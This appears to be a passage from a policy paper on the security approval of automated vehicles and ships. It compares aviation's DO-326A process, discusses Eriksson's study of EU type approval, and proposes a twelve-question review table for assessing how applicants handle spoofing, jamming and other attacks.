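Aviation has a separate airworthiness security process, published as DO-326A in the United States and ED-202A in Europe. Engineers carry it out alongside the safety assessment and use the same severity ratings for harm to the aircraft. Companion guidance covers security after the aircraft enters service. A similar link between safety and security analyses would help address the gap between the ADS and cybersecurity approvals for road vehicles.

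The scope of the aviation process transfers less well to autonomous vehicles and ships, because it covers unauthorised electronic interaction, including malware and forged data, but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. An authority that copied it unchanged would have a good procedure for attacks through a shuttle's maintenance port, but would still need one for jamming from beside a shipping channel.

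### Uncertainty that remains after approval

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) is the most recent study of how European approval deals with such uncertainty. It examines EU Regulation 2022/1426 and starts from three kinds of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified in algorithms: companies keep them secret, most people lack the skills to read them, and machine-learning models work in ways that are hard for anyone to follow. Eriksson extends this framework to behaviour that emerges only when a vehicle interacts with an open physical environment.

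Eriksson finds that the regulation changed vehicle approval in three ways: ODDs limit the scope of automated driving, scenario tests evaluate the behaviour of the whole system instead of the mechanisms of its parts, and on-road testing and monitoring after sale remove the boundary between testing and deployment. He concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainties and risks. In his account, regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology once vehicles are on the market, which makes the public subjects in an expanding experiment.

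The analysis concerns automated driving in general, but it also applies closely to attacks. Herley's argument implies that no approval procedure could have resolved the question of stronger attacks in advance, so some uncertainty would remain under any regulation. An ODD reduces that uncertainty only for conditions the vehicle can recognise.

Learning after deployment is also less reliable for attacks than for faults, because an attacker can wait until the fleet is larger. Monitoring for attacks needs its own indicators, such as how often position sources disagree and how close each disagreement comes to the threshold. Indicators chosen to predict crashes could miss an attack. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested several such measures on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring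 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a spoofed shuttle could keep a perfect distance from the car ahead while leaving its route.

### A review procedure

The questions below start with document checks and leave expensive tests until later, so that an assessor can return a weak application early. They are a proposal, and an authority still needs a basis in the applicable rules to refuse an application, such as the duty to cover reasonably foreseeable situations on the road or to detect interference at sea. For road vehicles, authorities can raise doubtful cases in the UN's workshop on implementing the ADS rules, which first met on 15 October 2026.

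| Question | Evidence that answers it | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What happens under each listed attack? | A decision to withstand it, escape from it or keep it out | An attack without a decision, or the clause "no attacker present" |
| 2. How can the assessor check each claim? | Claims sorted into measurements, tests, audits and assumptions | The applicant presents an assumption as a verified fact |
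| 3. Can the system observe each limit on which its response depends? | Quantity, threshold, duration and rule for missing data | Nothing on board can observe the limit |
| 4. Is the limit safe if the attacker knows it? | A calculation for an attacker who stays just below the threshold | Safety depends on keeping the number secret |
| 5. What does the applicant assume attackers cannot do? | A reason, owner and review date for each assumption | No reason, or a published attack that contradicts it |
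| 6. Can one attack defeat both a function and its monitor? | Every input traced to its physical source, including clocks | A shared source, and no other protection |
| 7. Did the limit survive an attacker who adapts? | Raw logs, number of attempts and worst run; the authority repeats some runs | An unexplained failure within the limit, or withheld logs |
| 8. Does the fallback work while the attack continues? | Fallback tests under attack, and the number of vehicles that could stop together | The fallback needs something that the attack disables |
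| 9. Do the controls that keep attacks out work? | Sampled records, penetration tests and timed drills | Nobody is responsible, or the response takes longer than the limit allows |
| 10. What happens after an update or a new attack? | List of dependencies, expiry date, review triggers and narrower limits agreed in advance | The claim has no expiry date, or nobody would repeat the tests |
| 11. Could investigators recognise an attack? | A sample log with separate position sources and remote commands | The log keeps only the final position estimate |
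| 12. Has a competent security reviewer seen the evidence? | A report with reasons, from a reviewer the authority chose | The reviewer lacked the skills or access to judge the main assumptions |
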